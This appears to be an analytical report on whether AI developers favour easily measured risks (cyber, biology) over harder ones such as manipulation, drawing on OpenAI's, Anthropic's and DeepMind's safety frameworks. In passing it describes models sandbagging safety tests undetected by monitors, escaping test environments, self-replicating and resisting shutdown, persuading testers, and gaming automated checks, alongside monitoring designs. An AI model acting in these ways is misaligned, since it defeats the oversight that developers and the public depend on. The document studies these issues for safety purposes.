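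In AI testing, the employer might be a developer that judges its safety team by how many evaluations the team completes before a release, or a funder that counts published benchmarks. A researcher who studied manipulation would produce fewer of either in a year. If the developer increased the rewards for testing, total testing could rise while work on manipulation fell.

The size of this effect depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people. A security specialist who builds hacking challenges may never have considered studying manipulation, in which case *k* is close to zero and rewarding the challenges does little harm. The effect can be larger in a general safety team with a fixed number of staff, where the same people could do either kind of work.

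Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could similarly set up a separate team for diffuse harms and not judge it by the number of tests it produces. The two economists support their wider theory with evidence from electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when performance was hard to measure. That setting is very different from AI testing, where this mechanism remains a reasonable conjecture.

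### The pressure of frequent releases

The pressure to reuse tests is easier to document. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations". It distinguished automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability from "deep dives", which include work with human experts and laboratory studies.

Every model covered by the policy had to take the automated tests before release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then reviewed the results and could ask for a deep dive if it needed more evidence. If the scores stayed below preset levels, the group could decide that no further action was necessary. The automated test results therefore helped determine whether anyone carried out the more demanding deep dive.

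In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, OpenAI said it would continue to use deep dives to make sure its automated tests were "measuring the right things". But the automated tests covered only the policy's main risk categories, and a danger had to be measurable to become one of them.

Reuse favours some kinds of test because of how their costs are spread. If a test costs *F* to build and *c* to run, and developers use it on *n* models, the cost per model is:

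*F* / *n* + *c*

If the $2.9 million biology benchmark that METR cites were used to test twenty models, building it would cost $145,000 per model. A laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would need new participants for every model, so most of its $1.9 million cost would recur. The benchmark's cost advantage therefore grows as developers release models more often.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also contains evidence of time pressure, in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic acknowledged there that it had used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart, giving outside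 testers only days and automating more and more of the evaluation.

These sources show that release schedules push developers towards automated tests they can rerun, but not that this moves effort from one risk domain to another. A developer could also automate a test of persuasion, for example by having a second AI model play the person the first tries to persuade, although real people might not respond in the same way.

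Developers sometimes add new tests as well as repeating old ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used some cyber benchmarks that had not appeared in any of its earlier system cards, although cyber already had many tests.

Developers might be able to drop some familiar tests without losing much information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from a few of their other scores and older models' results. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error fell from 12 points with one known score to 3.7 with ten. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 6 points to 1.3. These were general benchmarks, and dangerous capability tests may be harder to predict. If they are similarly predictable, developers could run fewer of them and spend the time on dangers that have no test yet.

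A test that is easy to repeat can also be broad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take a representative sample of real user conversations and have the new model respond in them. They then look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance and estimate how common each would be after release. They still recommend conventional tests for rare, severe dangers. The method also examines one conversation at a time, so it would probably miss harms spread across many conversations.

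Testers could also have more time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a developer may use a new model internally for other work. It argues that some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many AI agents working together, are harder to bring out in a short test. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, which could give those groups a head start. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

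*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Testers who get extra time may still spend it on a danger they already know how to score.

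## When is it reasonable to test what is easiest to test?

It is reasonable to begin with the easiest tests, as long as testers move on once a harder test would be more useful for the time and money it takes. Testing the most easily measured dangers first is also defensible because they may arrive soonest, and because testing a model may be the wrong way to assess some of the others.

### How long to search under the lamp

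Mathematicians solved a version of the lost-keys problem in the 1960s. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out the result. An object lies in one of several boxes. Each box takes a certain time to search, and a search can miss the object even when it is there. To find it as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest value of:

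chance that the object is there × chance that a search would find it / time the search takes

Suppose the man in the joke thinks there is an 80% chance his keys are in the dark alley and a 20% chance they are under the lamp. Looking under the lamp takes one minute and would find the keys 90% of the time if they were there. Searching the alley takes two minutes and would find them 10% of the time if they were there. His chance of finding the keys per minute of searching is 0.2 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.18 under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.04 in the alley, so he should start under the lamp, although the keys are probably in the alley. If he finds nothing, the chance per minute drops to about 0.02 under the lamp and rises to about 0.05 in the alley. He should then search the alley up to eight times before looking under the lamp again.

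A similar rule can guide testing. The next unit of effort should go to the risk domain with the highest value of:

*R* × *P* / *C*

Here *R* is the domain's risk share, *P* is the chance that the result changes a decision, and *C* is the cost. In an imaginary example, Domain A has a risk share of 20, and a test costs 1. The first test has a 0.5 chance of changing a decision, and the chance halves with each further test. Domain B has a risk share of 40, but a test costs 5 and has only a 0.05 chance of changing a decision.

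| Next test | Calculation | Value for its cost |
|---|---|---|
| First in A | 20 × 0.5 / 1 | 10 |
| Second in A | 20 × 0.25 / 1 | 5 |
| Third in A | 20 × 0.125 / 1 | 2.5 |
| Fourth in A | 20 × 0.0625 / 1 | 1.25 |
| Fifth in A | 20 × 0.03125 / 1 | 0.625 |
| First in B | 40 × 0.05 / 5 | 0.4 |
| Sixth in A | 20 × 0.015625 / 1 | 0.3125 |

A sensible tester runs five tests in A and then turns to B. A critic who counted tests then would find five in A and none in B, even though the tester was unbiased. After the first test in B, the count would be five to one, but the tester would have spent the same amount on each domain. Measurability bias begins with a sixth test in A before any in B. Before dividing by cost, any number of further tests in A would add at most 0.625 in total, while the first test in B would add 40 × 0.05 = 2.

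*P* may be low in B partly because nobody has worked out how to test B well. If research on methods raised *P* to 0.3, the first test in B would score 40 × 0.3 / 5 = 2.4. The tester should then switch to B after three tests in A, because the third test in A scores 2.5 and the fourth only 1.25.

The calculation should therefore include the value of building new tests. In this example, better methods raise the value of the first test in B from 2 to 12, before dividing by cost. Once the tester has finished five tests in A, a research project with an even chance of success would be worth funding at any cost up to 12.5, or at a higher cost if other developers could reuse the method.

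Nobody has reliable values for *R* and *P*, but one survey used a similar calculation. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Among the areas with enough responses, tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, with 20.22 out of 25, and cyber tests came fifth, with 19.13. These results support the current emphasis, though only three or four people rated each area, and tests for deception and persuasion, which are harder to score, came third with 20.19.

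The survey's design also favoured measurable work. Respondents rated an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements", and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on social factors. The survey could not show whether a study of diffuse harm would have scored higher than another cyber test.

### Cheap tests as a first screen

European Union law provides another reason to start with easy tests. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but regulators must keep their demands proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying.

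Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The HonestCyberEval benchmark shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that still cannot exploit the flaw is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because a real attacker gets no such hint. If the model succeeds, a regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

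Testing what is easiest to test is reasonable when the test is an easier version of the dangerous task, because a model that fails the easier version will probably fail the dangerous one too. The slow loss of people's ability to check claims has no obvious easier version to test, since a model could fail every quiz about manipulation and still contribute to it.

The proposal also compares only tests for the same risk, so it could help a regulator choose between three cyber tests but not between cyber and manipulation. Even within one domain, Mougan and colleagues call it "an open challenge" to determine how much information a test provides and weigh that against its burden. Anyone who applies the rule above has the same difficulty with *P*.

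### Where the rule can go wrong

Judging tests one at a time can make a worthwhile programme appear worthless. Information has value when it changes what someone does, so a small amount may be worth nothing. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz observed this in 1984, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains it.

Suppose a developer would delay a release if it thought there was at least a 30% chance that a model was dangerously manipulative. It now puts the chance at 10%, and a small pilot study could raise that to 20% at most, so the pilot alone cannot change the decision, but a larger study might. In the earlier example, suppose that one or two tests in B could not change the decision, but three together, at a cost of 15, had a 0.6 chance of doing so. The set of three would score 40 × 0.6 / 15 = 1.6 and should come before the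 fourth test in A, but a tester who considered only single tests would never start it.

Whitmeyer also shows that this problem depends on how one measures information and which information one gets. Under a natural measure, a small amount of information has some value if people can choose the most useful information of that amount, but almost always has none if they get the least useful. Testers in a new domain may be closer to the second case, because they do not yet know which questions are useful.

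The same mathematics can also favour testing fewer things. According to *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, someone comparing many identical options on a limited budget often does better to ignore some completely than to test all of them a little. This is a good reason not to spread effort thinly over every danger, but it doesn't justify choosing the dangers that are easiest to score.

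A field can also get stuck when each researcher makes the best immediate choice. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) presents a model in which researchers take turns choosing a source of information, and everyone sees the results. Each researcher picks the source that reduces uncertainty most at that moment. For example, researchers studying how sleep loss affects depression can measure the hormone cortisol in saliva, but measuring dopamine directly requires placing electrodes in the brain. Better methods for measuring cortisol make the next cortisol study more attractive, even if the field would eventually learn more from studying dopamine.

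Liang and Mu call this a learning trap. The researchers in their model all want to learn the same thing, whereas the agents in Hoelzemann and colleagues' model stay with a known project because exploring would lower their own expected earnings. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) explains that a community can give up on a source too early because it adds little given what the community currently believes. Cyber testing could become such a trap because each benchmark produces software and human results that make the next one easier to build and interpret.

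The trap is not inevitable, because some combinations of sources lead researchers to the best sources. If the facts stay the same, trapped researchers still learn the truth eventually, but possibly very slowly. The losses can be much larger if the facts keep changing, as they do when new AI models appear every few months. Liang and Mu find that a policymaker can break a trap by providing enough kinds of free information, or by rewarding people for conclusions based on many rounds of research. For example, a government could pay for the first good manipulation tests and give them away.

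The rule also treats risk shares as fixed, but an attacker can respond to what developers test. In Lidbetter's game, an opponent hides the object to make the search last as long as possible. If the searcher never opens a certain box, the opponent can hide the object there and the search never ends. A natural strategy for the opponent is to favour boxes that are slow to search and in which searches often fail. With the lamp and alley figures above, this means choosing the alley about 95% of the time. Similarly, a group planning an influence campaign could use abilities that developers neither test nor guard. A diffuse harm that nobody plans would not shift in response to testing.

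People may also fail to do the calculation at all. Analytics (2014) describes the "measurement inversion", which the decision consultant Douglas Hubbard found in more than 80 analyses of major decisions. Almost every time, what clients had been measuring was very different from what they needed to measure. In an earlier set of about 20 technology investments, quoted in the blog post *Missing Measurements*, the variables on which clients had spent the most time usually had little or no information value. These were all one consultant's clients and none of the cases concerned AI testing, but the results are a reason not to assume that people who test something heavily have carefully estimated the value of testing it.

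### Skills that are easy to check may improve first

Ease of scoring could also make a danger more urgent. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which a program checks each answer and often returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. This version is especially useful for mathematics and coding.

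Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had an agreed answer and a fast, reliable check that can run on many answers at once. Developers therefore tend to train and test models on the same kinds of task. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that a task suits this training if the model can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward. Capture-the-flag challenges meet all three conditions, so developers can use them to teach hacking as well as to test it.

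If this is right, ease of scoring influences both what models become good at and what testers measure. Testers might concentrate on cyber because models are becoming dangerous fastest there, rather than because it is convenient to test. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. For work that is harder to check, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a "reliability cliff", where the reward's agreement with the truth falls sharply once a program can no longer verify it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner expects capabilities to remain extremely uneven.

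The common cause would explain why cyber dangers appear first, but it wouldn't show whether they account for most of the harm. If manipulation becomes dangerous two years after cyber capabilities do, and a good test for it takes two years to develop, testers should start developing that test now.

Developers also train models on work that is hard to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that training on people's judgements is still necessary for subjective tasks. A model that learns which answers people prefer may also learn what persuades them, so it could become more persuasive even without an automatic check. A newer method, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), uses rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, to extend training in domains that have no automatic check.

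Capability may also be rising where nobody has managed to measure it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, describes giving 12 models from a three-year period the same task of reproducing a piece of research. Finer measurement showed steady progress years before the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The first models' attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. One task is limited evidence, but it shows how testers could conclude that a danger can't be tested when the model they tried was just too weak.

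High scores on easily checked tasks can overstate capability, too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a model can exploit even a reliable automatic check "because the check isn't the goal". If developers train and test on similar checks, part of the apparent rise in capability may come from models learning to satisfy the checks. Such learning cannot account for the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved real computer systems, so the common-cause argument remains strong for cyber. The argument is a much weaker explanation for the many exam questions in biology, where physical work still limits what a model can help someone do.

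### Risks that come from markets and institutions

Testing a model may be the wrong way to assess harms that depend mostly on how people and organisations use it. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which needs an audience and access to platforms to have political influence. The same model could have little effect in one country and a large effect in another, depending on each country's media and election rules. Developers know their models well but have no special knowledge of elections. On this view, they should test for cyber and biological dangers, while regulators and social scientists study the rest.

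This is a good argument against trying to measure every danger by testing models. A persuasion test that ignored the audience might falsely reassure or alarm people, and would use money that could have funded a study of real elections.

The division-of-labour argument justifies low coverage of a danger in model tests only if another institution is studying that danger and can influence decisions about the model. If developers leave manipulation to regulators, for example, and no regulator has the staff or data to study it, the danger goes unexamined.

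Dividing the work can also hide some dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against assessing components separately when the important behaviour appears only when they work together. A developer might find a model only moderately persuasive and a regulator might find the election rules adequate, yet neither would have examined the model connected to a platform that sends each voter a different message. Mougan and colleagues argue that a useful evaluation should consider how people can access a model and which platforms include it. Developers can test some of these conditions themselves, and they hold usage records that outside researchers usually cannot see.

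### Four criteria for a worthwhile test

Some proposed tests are probably not worth building, however important their subject. In July 2024, Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worried that people were building evaluations because something had to be done and an evaluation was something. Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested four criteria and said that many proposals failed all of them:

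1. Researchers can measure the thing with scientific rigour.
2. The test gives useful information across a wide range of abilities, not just around a single threshold.
3. It focuses on capabilities that are clearly worrying.
4. It motivates a useful response.

The first criterion counts ease of measurement as part of a test's quality. Ngo argued that tests of a model alone often give nonsensical predictions of its effect on science or the economy, because that effect depends on society and on how people deploy the model. Each arbitrary choice in a complicated test gives its designer another way to reach a preferred result, so a simple test is more convincing to outsiders. A bad test of a diffuse harm could be worse than no test if people trusted its numerical result more than a guess deserves.

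Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports the second criterion, saying that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement, for instance by giving credit for milestones within a task. It also says that ethics or cost can rule out a full test, which leaves proxies such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A rigorous score may therefore measure only a small part of the danger, even in a domain that is easy to score.

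The third criterion depends on which people a test is meant to worry. Ngo counted hacking and deception as widespread concerns, but thought automated AI research would alarm only people who already feared extreme risks. However, seeing a capability work can change people's concerns, so a test might help create the concern that this criterion requires beforehand.

The first criterion is sound advice for choosing single tests, but using it to choose between whole dangers would produce measurability bias, because a danger that nobody can yet measure rigorously would never receive the research needed to measure it. Ngo was advising people on how to design evaluations, not how to divide all safety work between dangers, and presented the criteria as concerns rather than firm conclusions.

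The fourth criterion allows for work on dangers that are harder to test. Ngo thought that when nobody knows what a test result should lead to, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly recommends starting with the decision that the evaluation will inform, then choosing the threat model, the capability to test and the threshold. If the danger is that people slowly lose the ability to check claims, a developer would first decide what it could change, such as how prominently a model shows its sources. It could then look for evidence that would justify the change, even if that evidence never became a benchmark score.

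## Do AI developers choose risk domains by whether they can be measured?

OpenAI chooses risk domains partly by whether they can be measured. Its main safety policy makes measurability one of five conditions that a danger must meet before the company routinely tests new models for it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no such condition, although Anthropic cites ease of assessment as one reason for testing some dangers first. OpenAI's condition helps to explain why some dangers from autonomous AI are on a secondary list. It is a poor explanation for the company's most disputed change, the removal of persuasion, because researchers can measure persuasion fairly well.

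### OpenAI's five criteria

The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has a main list of dangers, called Tracked Categories. A capability belongs on it only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
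3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible measure could then prevent it.

The criteria fit a case such as a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help. The path to harm is clear, testers can examine parts of it, an outbreak could kill thousands, few novices could have made the pathogen in 2021, and nobody can recall a virus after its release. The slow loss of people's ability to check claims would fail at least two of the criteria, because no existing test closely tracks it and its effects would take years to appear, which might leave time to reverse them.

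Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself.

OpenAI explicitly requires that a risk be measurable, and it credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria. The February 2025 version of Meta's framework had no separate criterion for measurability, but it treated a risk as plausible only if Meta could define a threat scenario to simulate.

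### What "measurable" requires

The criterion requires a close connection between the test and the harm, which many cheap tests lack. It is broader than ease of scoring because the test need not be quick, cheap or graded by a program, so an eight-week laboratory trial would qualify. A developer that followed the wording strictly might have to reject a multiple-choice quiz and pay for the trial.

In its announcement of the policy, however, OpenAI described Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations". This condition is harder to meet than the criterion, which a danger satisfies if OpenAI could build a good test for it. Under the announcement's description, somebody must already have built one, so a danger that testers have neglected would stay off the main list.

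OpenAI seems to be more lenient with dangers already on the list. It still used the 2025 thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the higher of the two biology thresholds, which covers models that can help experts develop dangerous new agents or can engineer a biological threat without human intervention. In one test, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "not directly threat relevant" but argues that predicting how a virus evolves requires complex biological understanding, which in a more advanced form could help someone design a pathogen.

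For this test and two others, OpenAI says it is difficult to decide what score should count as a warning. It chose preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the threshold is 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.35, Astra's score would have counted as a sign of the most dangerous level of capability.

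These difficulties don't justify removing biology from the main list, but they show that OpenAI can count a danger as "measurable" even when its tests are loosely linked to harm and the warning level is a matter of judgement. OpenAI might not accept that a newly proposed danger with equally uncertain tests has mature evaluations.

### The Research Categories

Capabilities that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. OpenAI puts some there because they need more research and better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously. It includes others because they could weaken the safeguards against dangers on the main list, even though they do not cause severe harm directly.

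| Research Category | Apparent reason for its place | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Threat model not mature | If the model is highly capable in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against the model itself |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Threat model not mature | Move it to the Tracked Categories |
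| Nuclear and radiological: helping someone create such a threat | Full study requires classified information, and physical barriers are high | Strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Sandbagging: performing worse in a safety test than in real use | Could invalidate other tests | Find a way to draw out the model's full ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
| Undermining safeguards: for example, deceiving or sabotaging the systems that oversee it | Could defeat other protections | Require safeguards that withstand such behaviour |

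OpenAI states its reasons for the first three. For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, it doesn't say which of its two general reasons applies, but its descriptions of both fit the one about weakened safeguards.

OpenAI commits to much more for Tracked Categories than for Research Categories. For each Tracked Category, it sets thresholds called High and Critical, tests every covered model before release and publishes information about the results. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on better measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no thresholds for these categories, so a test result in one of them cannot by itself delay a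 release.

Autonomy, replication and nuclear dangers were all on the main list in the previous version. Moving them off that list is the best evidence of measurability bias in the policy, because OpenAI reduced its commitments on all three and gave the difficulty of assessing them as part of the reason.

But that evidence is ambiguous, because an immature threat model could mean that a danger fails the "plausible" criterion instead of the "measurable" one. The two are hard to separate, since testers who don't know how a harm would happen also don't know what to measure. For nuclear weapons, testing is partly hindered by the law on classified information, but OpenAI also argues that the need for fissile material and special equipment makes success difficult. That argument is about risk, and would be a reason to give the danger less attention even if it were easy to test.

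Replication is the critics' strongest case of the three. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the change for nuclear dangers but objected to the changes for autonomy and replication. He pointed out that RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication, had appeared the same week, with results suggesting that models were close to having the ability. If that is right, OpenAI moved replication to the secondary list just as testers were learning to measure it.

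### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was also on the main list until April 2025. The previous version's Critical level, as Mowshowitz quotes it, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In the new version, persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

If OpenAI had considered persuasion dangerous but too hard to measure, it could have listed it among the Research Categories under its own rules. This is a good reason to doubt that measurability was the problem. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that risks from persuasion do not fit the framework, which covers only harms that meet its definition of "severe". It said it would address those risks through its rules against political manipulation and campaigning, and by investigating influence operations that use its products.

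Persuasion is also one of the easier social dangers to test. OpenAI had already tested it under the earlier policy, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o as just reaching medium risk for persuasive text. Later experiments were much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 on almost 77,000 people in the UK who discussed political issues with AI models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues, asking participants how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation. The design was precise enough to compare ways of making a model persuasive. Additional training for persuasion and the instructions given to the model mattered more than personalising its arguments, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

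OpenAI could reply that such experiments do not meet its criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The experiments measure how far opinions move after a conversation. A model that shifts people's answers by several points on a 100-point scale might have little effect on an election in which voters hear from many sources. This is a fair point, but the test of mutations in bacterial viruses is also very different from a biological attack. If OpenAI accepts a loose proxy for biology, it would need to explain why it does not accept one for persuasion.

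Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the reason for this requirement, which is that society can wait to deal with some harms until after they begin. But he argued that people may be unable to reverse the harm from persuasion, because the model would have persuaded them not to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its testers that it was not very persuasive.

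OpenAI referred to the definition of severe harm when it explained why it excluded persuasion, so severity may have mattered as much as speed or reversibility. Either way, the reason was something other than the lack of a test.

The definition of severity still favors harms that can be measured, because it is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Suppose a campaign persuaded millions of people to distrust an honest election. Many would consider this a very serious harm, but investigators might be unable to attribute any number of deaths or dollars to it. Testers can measure a model's ability to persuade in an afternoon of conversations, but there are no agreed units for the damage. A developer that defines severity this way will tend to exclude harms to politics and public knowledge, even if it has excellent tests for the capabilities that cause them.

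### Why self-improvement stayed

Self-improvement stayed on the main list even though it is hard to measure. OpenAI says a model reaches the High threshold when its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. To check this directly, OpenAI would have to estimate how much its researchers would have achieved without the model, which is hard because the models, the staff and the research have all changed since 2024.

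OpenAI offers two definitions of the Critical threshold. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which a new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI can observe the second only afterwards. Over three months, it could have built about three more generations of models by the time it was sure that it had crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz calculated.

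OpenAI said it gave self-improvement its own category because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It added only that it tested self-improvement differently from other kinds of autonomy. It worried that AI progress could become too fast for people to follow, with consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI apparently judged this serious enough to justify difficult thresholds and partial tests.

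OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list and kept self-improvement, the opposite of what we would expect if it chose categories mainly by ease of measurement. The choice fits better with OpenAI first deciding which dangers could be catastrophic and then using the criteria to describe that view. Two cases cannot prove this, and the treatment of autonomy and replication is evidence against it. But the two cases show that a written measurability requirement is weak evidence of how OpenAI chose the list.

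### Dangers that nobody has named

Mowshowitz objected more generally that the framework covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure. He argued that a developer will fail if it defends only against threats it can describe in detail, particularly against a capable autonomous model. The 2023 version treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of danger. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would instead revise the policy once a new danger became known.

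Fortune (2025) reported that the new version had split experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories and greater attention to replication and evasion of safeguards. It is also hard to imagine a test for an unnamed danger, because without a threat model, testers cannot say what the model should attempt or what result should stop a release.

The best reply to Mowshowitz is that the Research Categories are meant to produce the missing measurements. OpenAI says it is investing in threat models and rigorous tests for these categories, and regularly reviews whether new findings justify a change. There is some evidence of progress. The Astra system card reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it was able to underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.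 A model must now go through these tests before employees can use it internally, so dangers outside the main list can affect how a model is used.

The reply is limited because the framework sets no budget for the research and no deadline for moving a capability to the main list. The reply also does not apply to persuasion, which is not a Research Category.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a difficult case for both sides. OpenAI had named the relevant dangers more than a year earlier. In explaining its cyber thresholds, it had warned that a model able to act autonomously and escape its test environment could make every other risk harder to control. But OpenAI did not monitor for these dangers everywhere. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the uses and training runs it considered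 riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI then said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which it dated to 2023. The new approach includes monitoring all training and testing in which models above a certain capability use tools. Automated detectors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

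A monitor of this kind requires less advance knowledge than a capability test. It can detect that a model has entered a system without permission even if nobody predicted why it would. In September, OpenAI added another source of evidence that does not depend on a score. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking and disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways, and was published with six reports. Both measures address part of Mowshowitz's objection, but only for harmful actions that leave a trace in a computer system. A model that gradually changes what people believe would not set off an alarm for data theft.

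### What the law added to OpenAI's list

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, provides something close to an experiment, because outside rules influenced its list of dangers. OpenAI wrote it in 2026 to meet the requirements of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on frontier models. It covers the four risks that the EU code names: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its own approach.

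The new document does not require risks to be measurable, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It includes any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It therefore lists manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary policy a year earlier.

OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three dangers. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber, weapons and loss of control, but says it is in the early stages of finding an approach to manipulation. Each of the other dangers has three risk tiers, which describe increasingly dangerous levels of capability, while manipulation has no tiers. The law could make OpenAI list manipulation as a danger, but listing it did not lead to a threshold for test results.

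Difficulty of measurement cannot be the only reason OpenAI wrote no tiers for manipulation, because it wrote them for loss of control, which is also hard to measure. It calls those tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says that they may change a lot. OpenAI explains the omission of manipulation by saying that developers can best deal with many kinds of it by monitoring a model after release rather than testing it beforehand.

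This argument is sensible for influence operations. A campaign may use hundreds of accounts, and OpenAI can look for patterns in its records that no test before release could reveal. But monitoring cannot inform the decision to release the model. It is also better at finding organised campaigns than at detecting a small effect on millions of ordinary users who are not breaking any rules.

### The other developers

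Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. OpenAI's criteria therefore cannot represent the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, does not require a risk to be measurable to be included. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, which can include evidence other than test scores. Two of the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns the automation of research. None of the four is specifically about cyber attacks,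 although they are the easiest danger to score.

Ease of measurement affects what Anthropic tests within the threshold for automated research. The threshold covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because, it says, this field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also says that AI research probably suits the models' current strengths, and that faster AI research could bring forward all the other dangers. The first reason closely matches the streetlight effect, but the other two would justify the choice even if all the fields were equally easy to test.

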